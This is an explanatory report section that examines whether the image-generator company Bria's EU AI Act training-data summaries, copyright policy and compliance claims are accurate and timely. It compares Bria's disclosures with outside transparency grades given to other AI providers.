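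Bria has nevertheless signed the marking code, which is voluntary and separate from the General-Purpose AI Code. The Commission published the final text on 10 June 2026 (European Commission, *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice*, 2026). As of 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed Bria under both of the code's sections, one for providers and one for businesses that use generative AI. The providers' section had 103 signatories and the other had 219, from a total of 266 different organisations, so 56 must have signed both. Getty Images and Black Forest Labs also signed both, while OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta signed only the providers' section.

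### Bria's interest in strict rules

Bria would profit from most of the rules it recommends. It pays for its training data and many competitors do not, so a general duty to license would raise their costs more than its own. A purchasing preference for licensed models would bring it customers. Digiday reported that Getty Images, which supplies Bria with pictures, was a minority investor in the company by 2023. Getty also stands to earn more if more developers need licences.

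This interest is a good reason to ask how much Bria's experience proves, but it does not make Bria's argument wrong. Developers that train on unlicensed work have their own interest in rules that let them continue.

Bria has trained image generators, found paying customers and, by its own account, closed a second major funding round by early 2025. This is evidence that a company can sell a model trained on licensed pictures. Bria gives no profit figures in any of these statements, so they don't show whether the business makes money.

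Bria also tells policymakers and courts that there is "no need to choose between fostering AI progress and protecting creators". Its record supports this only for image generation, where a few dozen agencies can supply hundreds of millions of pictures. Developers of large language models would have to license text from far more owners, and Bria has not shown that they could afford to.

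## Do Bria's published documents support its claims?

Bria's documents are consistent with its main claim, that it licensed the pictures it trains its models on, although outsiders cannot see the contracts. The documents give less support to some of its broader claims. Bria's models contain parts that other organisations trained, some of them on text from the web. Bria also published its summary for FIBO nine months late, and the technical form it says it made public is not among its compliance documents.

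### The summary for Bria 3.2

In its public summary for Bria 3.2, Bria reports 479 million licensed images and up to 19.2 billion tokens of captions. The captions therefore average up to about 40 tokens per image, or roughly 30 English words. Bria answers "No" when asked whether it used publicly available datasets, crawlers, user data or synthetic data. It has given the same figures and answers since September 2025. Bria names no licensor, and the European Commission does not ask for names in its template.

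As of August 2026, Bria had not named the third-party AI models that wrote the captions. It may still answer "No" to the template's question about synthetic data, because the template doesn't count AI-written descriptions of images as synthetic data. But an image generator learns from captions which words go with which shapes and colours, so Bria 3.2 learned some of these associations from the unnamed models' output.

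### The parts Bria did not train

Bria entered "N/A" under model dependencies in September 2025 and again in January 2026. In version 2.0 of the summary, dated 2 August 2026, Bria disclosed that Bria 3.2 contains a text encoder and an image autoencoder that others trained.

A text encoder converts a prompt into numbers that represent its meaning, and these numbers guide the image generator. Bria 3.2 uses T5 version 1.1 XXL, which Google trained on the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a collection of web text from the Common Crawl archive.

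One half of the autoencoder compresses pictures into a much smaller grid of numbers. The generator works on this grid instead of on millions of pixels, which saves computation. The autoencoder's other half turns the finished grid back into a picture.

The licensed-data claim therefore covers only the part of the model that Bria trained, and Bria now says so. In its documentation, Hugging Face describes Bria 3.2 as "built entirely on licensed data". That description is wrong if the text encoder counts as part of the model, and Bria says the model incorporates the encoder.

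The text encoder, T5, makes little difference to photographers because it was trained on text and cannot reproduce a photograph. Writers have more reason to object, since their web pages may have helped train T5, while Bria's payments go to image suppliers.

The autoencoder concerns photographers more directly, because its makers trained it on images and it produces the final pixels of every output. It mainly learns to compress pictures in general and does not determine the subject, so it is an unlikely source of near-copies. Bria says only that the autoencoder in Bria 3.2 is open source and compresses images eightfold. Bria does not identify its name, maker or licence, although it promises in its copyright policy of the same date to identify every such component in the summary.

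Bria says it disclosed the components voluntarily, uses them under open licences and does not modify them. Their weights stay frozen during Bria's own training. Bria makes no representation about where the components' training data came from. It explains in the policy that open-source licences typically disclaim all warranties, so it cannot get the guarantees it demands from a picture agency. Instead, it checks that the licence allows commercial use, and it follows the licence's conditions on notices and attribution.

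The template supports Bria on the narrow point. The dependencies field is for models made by modifying another general-purpose model, and Bria says it trained its generator from scratch. Even a company that fine-tunes someone else's model only has to name that model and report the data it added.

However, the European Commission also wants the summary to cover data from all stages of training, and does not address frozen components inside a new model. If the AI Office treated T5 as part of Bria 3.2, Bria's "No" on publicly available datasets would be hard to defend, because the template lists Common Crawl snapshots as an example of such datasets.

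Bria made a parallel disclosure for FIBO, FIBO Lite and FIBO Edit on the same day. Their text encoder is SmolLM3-3B, which Hugging Face trained on 11.2 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and reasoning data. That is more than 90 times the amount of caption text that Bria reports for FIBO. At the usual six operations per parameter and token, the encoder alone took about twice the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model:

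6 × (3 × 10⁹ parameters) × (11.2 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 2.0 × 10²³ operations

Hugging Face has published a training summary for SmolLM3, and Bria refers readers to it. FIBO's autoencoder comes from Wan2.2, a video model by Alibaba. Bria says Alibaba has not published a training summary for that model.

Bria had used components of this kind before. Microsoft's catalogue entry for an earlier model, *Bria 2.3 Fast*, lists an autoencoder and a text encoder based on CLIP, a model that links text with images, but does not identify who trained them.

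### Softer wording in August 2026

Bria also toned down several other statements in August. The table compares its January and August documents.

| Subject | January 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to train only on licensed data | Covers all Bria's models | Covers the weights Bria trains |
| Effect of not crawling the web | "eliminates risks" from unlicensed content | "substantially reduces the copyright risk" |
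| Illegal material in the training data | Sourcing "inherently prevents" it | Sourcing "inherently limits" it |
| Marking of outputs | All AI-generated content is "distinctly marked" | Signed metadata, which other software can remove |
| Outputs showing recognisable people | "highly improbable" even with specific prompts | Bria dropped the statement |

The new versions are more accurate, but Bria did not carry the changes over to its product pages. Bria was still promising "zero copyright infringement risks for commercial users" on the model card for FIBO Edit on 22 August 2026, and on the card for FIBO-Edit 1.5 Base on 27 August. No choice of training data could guarantee this, if only because customers can upload someone else's picture and edit it.

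The sample code for FIBO-Edit 1.5 Base also uses Google's Gemini to turn the customer's instruction and source picture into a structured prompt. Bria does not have to mention this in a public summary, which covers only training, but a customer who wants a product free of unlicensed data would need to know about it.

### Two discrepancies in the FIBO documents

On FIBO's model card, Bria says it trained the model "exclusively" on long structured captions, which describe a picture's lighting, composition and other attributes and can run to 1,000 words or more. In the public summary, Bria says that fewer than 100 million of the 479 million images have such captions and that the rest (at least 79%) have shorter ones. The card may describe only a later phase of training, but Bria does not explain the difference.

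The other discrepancy concerns synthetic data. Bria answers "No" to the question about its use for all three FIBO models, but the *FIBO Lite* page describes making that model by distillation, in which one model is trained to imitate another. Image generators normally run twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and combine the results. Bria trained FIBO Lite to produce the combined result in a single run, which halves the computation per step, and then to take fewer steps.

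The template's section on synthetic data covers training "directly on the outputs of another AI model" and specifically mentions distillation, so Bria's answer of "No" is doubtful without an explanation. Bria may mean that it never created a separate set of artificial pictures, since a model can learn to imitate another while processing real ones. Distillation would not make the pictures any less licensed, because the model that FIBO Lite imitates appears to be Bria's own.

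### When the summaries were due

Bria published the summary for Bria 3.2 on 1 September 2025, 23 months before the end of that model's transitional period.

Few larger companies published a summary as quickly as Bria. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released major models since August without a meaningful summary. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries and had found only four by 20 January 2026, from Bria, Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative and the Polish project SpeakLeash.

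Bria published its summary for FIBO late. For models released after 2 August 2025, the European Commission says that providers should publish the summary no later than the day the model reaches the EU market. By Bria's account, FIBO reached the market on about 29 October 2025. Bria dated its first FIBO summary 2 August 2026, the day the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, and states that there were no previous versions. The summary was therefore nine months late for FIBO, eight months for FIBO Lite and six and a half months for FIBO Edit.

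When Bria reissued its compliance notice on 6 January 2026, FIBO and FIBO Lite were both on the market without a summary, which contradicts Bria's claim of full compliance.

The Commission allows one summary to cover several models only if the provider lists them in it. Bria's earlier summary listed only Bria 3.2, so it did not cover FIBO. In Bria's defence, it reports the same number of licensed images for both models, so the earlier summary already contained most of what rightsholders would later learn.

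The AI Accountability Lab's *FIBO* (2026) gives 30 March 2026 as the model's release date, which would shorten the delay to four months. A news item on FIBO's model card has the same date, which may explain the error. Bria's date is more credible because the company had no reason to overstate its own delay.

The same problem has arisen with FIBO 1.5, a further-trained version of FIBO that Bria announced on 24 August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists it among 46 models that appear to need a summary but have none that the lab could find. The lab calls this analysis preliminary. If FIBO 1.5 used no new training content, Bria could solve the problem by adding the model's name to the existing summary. Otherwise, it would need a short summary of the added data, with a link to the original summary.

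### An outside assessment

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades public summaries for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people can find and understand it). The lab's *Methodology* turns the template into 242 questions and weights each from 1 to 25 by importance. A summary earns full, half or no credit on each question that applies to it. In the original study, one researcher scored each summary and another checked the result.

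In its March 2026 assessment of Bria 3.2, the lab scored the January summary at 86.97% for transparency and 94.74% for usefulness. The summary received full transparency marks in every section on data sources. It lost points because Bria left out a version number, its own contact details, links to other documentation and a description of the languages in the training data.

Bria corrected all of these faults in August. Blankvoort and colleagues had contacted the four providers about their findings, though only the Swiss project had replied by the time they wrote the paper. Bria had probably read the lab's list, because the corrections match it so closely.

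The scores below come from the AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*. By December 2026, the lab had graded 64 summaries, and Bria's two were sixth and seventh in its list.

| Provider | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bria | Bria 3.2 | B+ (86%) | A+ (95%) |
| Bria | FIBO | B+ (85%) | A+ (96%) |
| Black Forest Labs | FLUX.3 | B (75%) | C (58%) |
| Adobe | Firefly | C+ (71%) | B+ (82%) |
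| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ (66%) | D+ (47%) |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | C (58%) | D+ (49%) |
| Midjourney | Image and video models | D (38%) | D+ (45%) |

All six of OpenAI's graded summaries and seven of Anthropic's eight received the same pair of grades. Anthropic's other summary, for Claude Haiku 5.5, did slightly better on transparency. Low grades were common. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticizes every provider for not listing the specific websites it crawled.

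Bria's lead over these companies comes partly from its business model. The lab notes that training only on licensed data "requires relatively little disclosure through the template". A company that crawls the web has to answer many questions about its crawling and can lose points on each. Bria answers "No" when asked whether it crawls, so the remaining questions don't apply and it gets full marks for the section. Companies with more to disclose can also do well. The lab gave its highest grades to the developer Pleias, which had to complete the section on public datasets.

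The grades also do not measure whether a summary is true. The AI Accountability Lab assumes that the information is correct unless the summary contradicts itself. It based Bria 3.2's high marks on the January summary, which did not mention T5, and did not list that omission as a fault. It also gave FIBO full marks on synthetic data, even though FIBO Lite is a distilled model. Even after Bria disclosed the outside components, the lab described FIBO as "trained entirely on licensed data".

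Although the lab has sometimes been too generous to Bria, it probably graded FIBO's transparency too low by its own rules. It marked FIBO down to about 66% on private data sources, saying that Bria had described its unlicensed private datasets too briefly. But Bria says it has no such datasets, and in March the lab gave full marks to Bria 3.2 for nearly the same sentence.

The December grade for Bria 3.2 also appears to be out of date. Its general information score is still 69%, as in March, while FIBO, whose summary follows the new format, scored 93%. The lab apparently had not yet graded version 2.0.

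### The missing Model Documentation Form

Bria said in September 2025 that it had published the Model Documentation Form, but neither that month's compliance packet nor the January 2026 one includes the form's technical details, such as training time and energy use. Both packets consist of a letter to customers, the compliance notice, the public summary and the copyright policy. The January packet opens with a list of four documents, which does not include the form. Bria still made the claim on its EU policy page in June 2026, again without the technical details. The August documents contain only the two public summaries and the copyright policy.

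In its letter to customers, Bria calls the packet itself "This Model Documentation Form" and says it includes all the information that the Code's transparency chapter requires. Bria may therefore have used the form's name for a collection of other documents. It may instead have completed a real form and given it only to customers, in which case its claim to have published the form is wrong. The Code did not require Bria to publish the form.

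In an independent search, the European Open Source AI Index had found little technical documentation for Bria 3.2 by December 2025. It found no datasheet, research paper or information on the training hardware, and it noted that the model card mainly explains how to use the model. Bria has been more open about some later models. For a fast version of FIBO-Edit 1.5, it gives the number of parameters, the arrangement of the layers and the names of the outside components, though this covers only a small part of the form.
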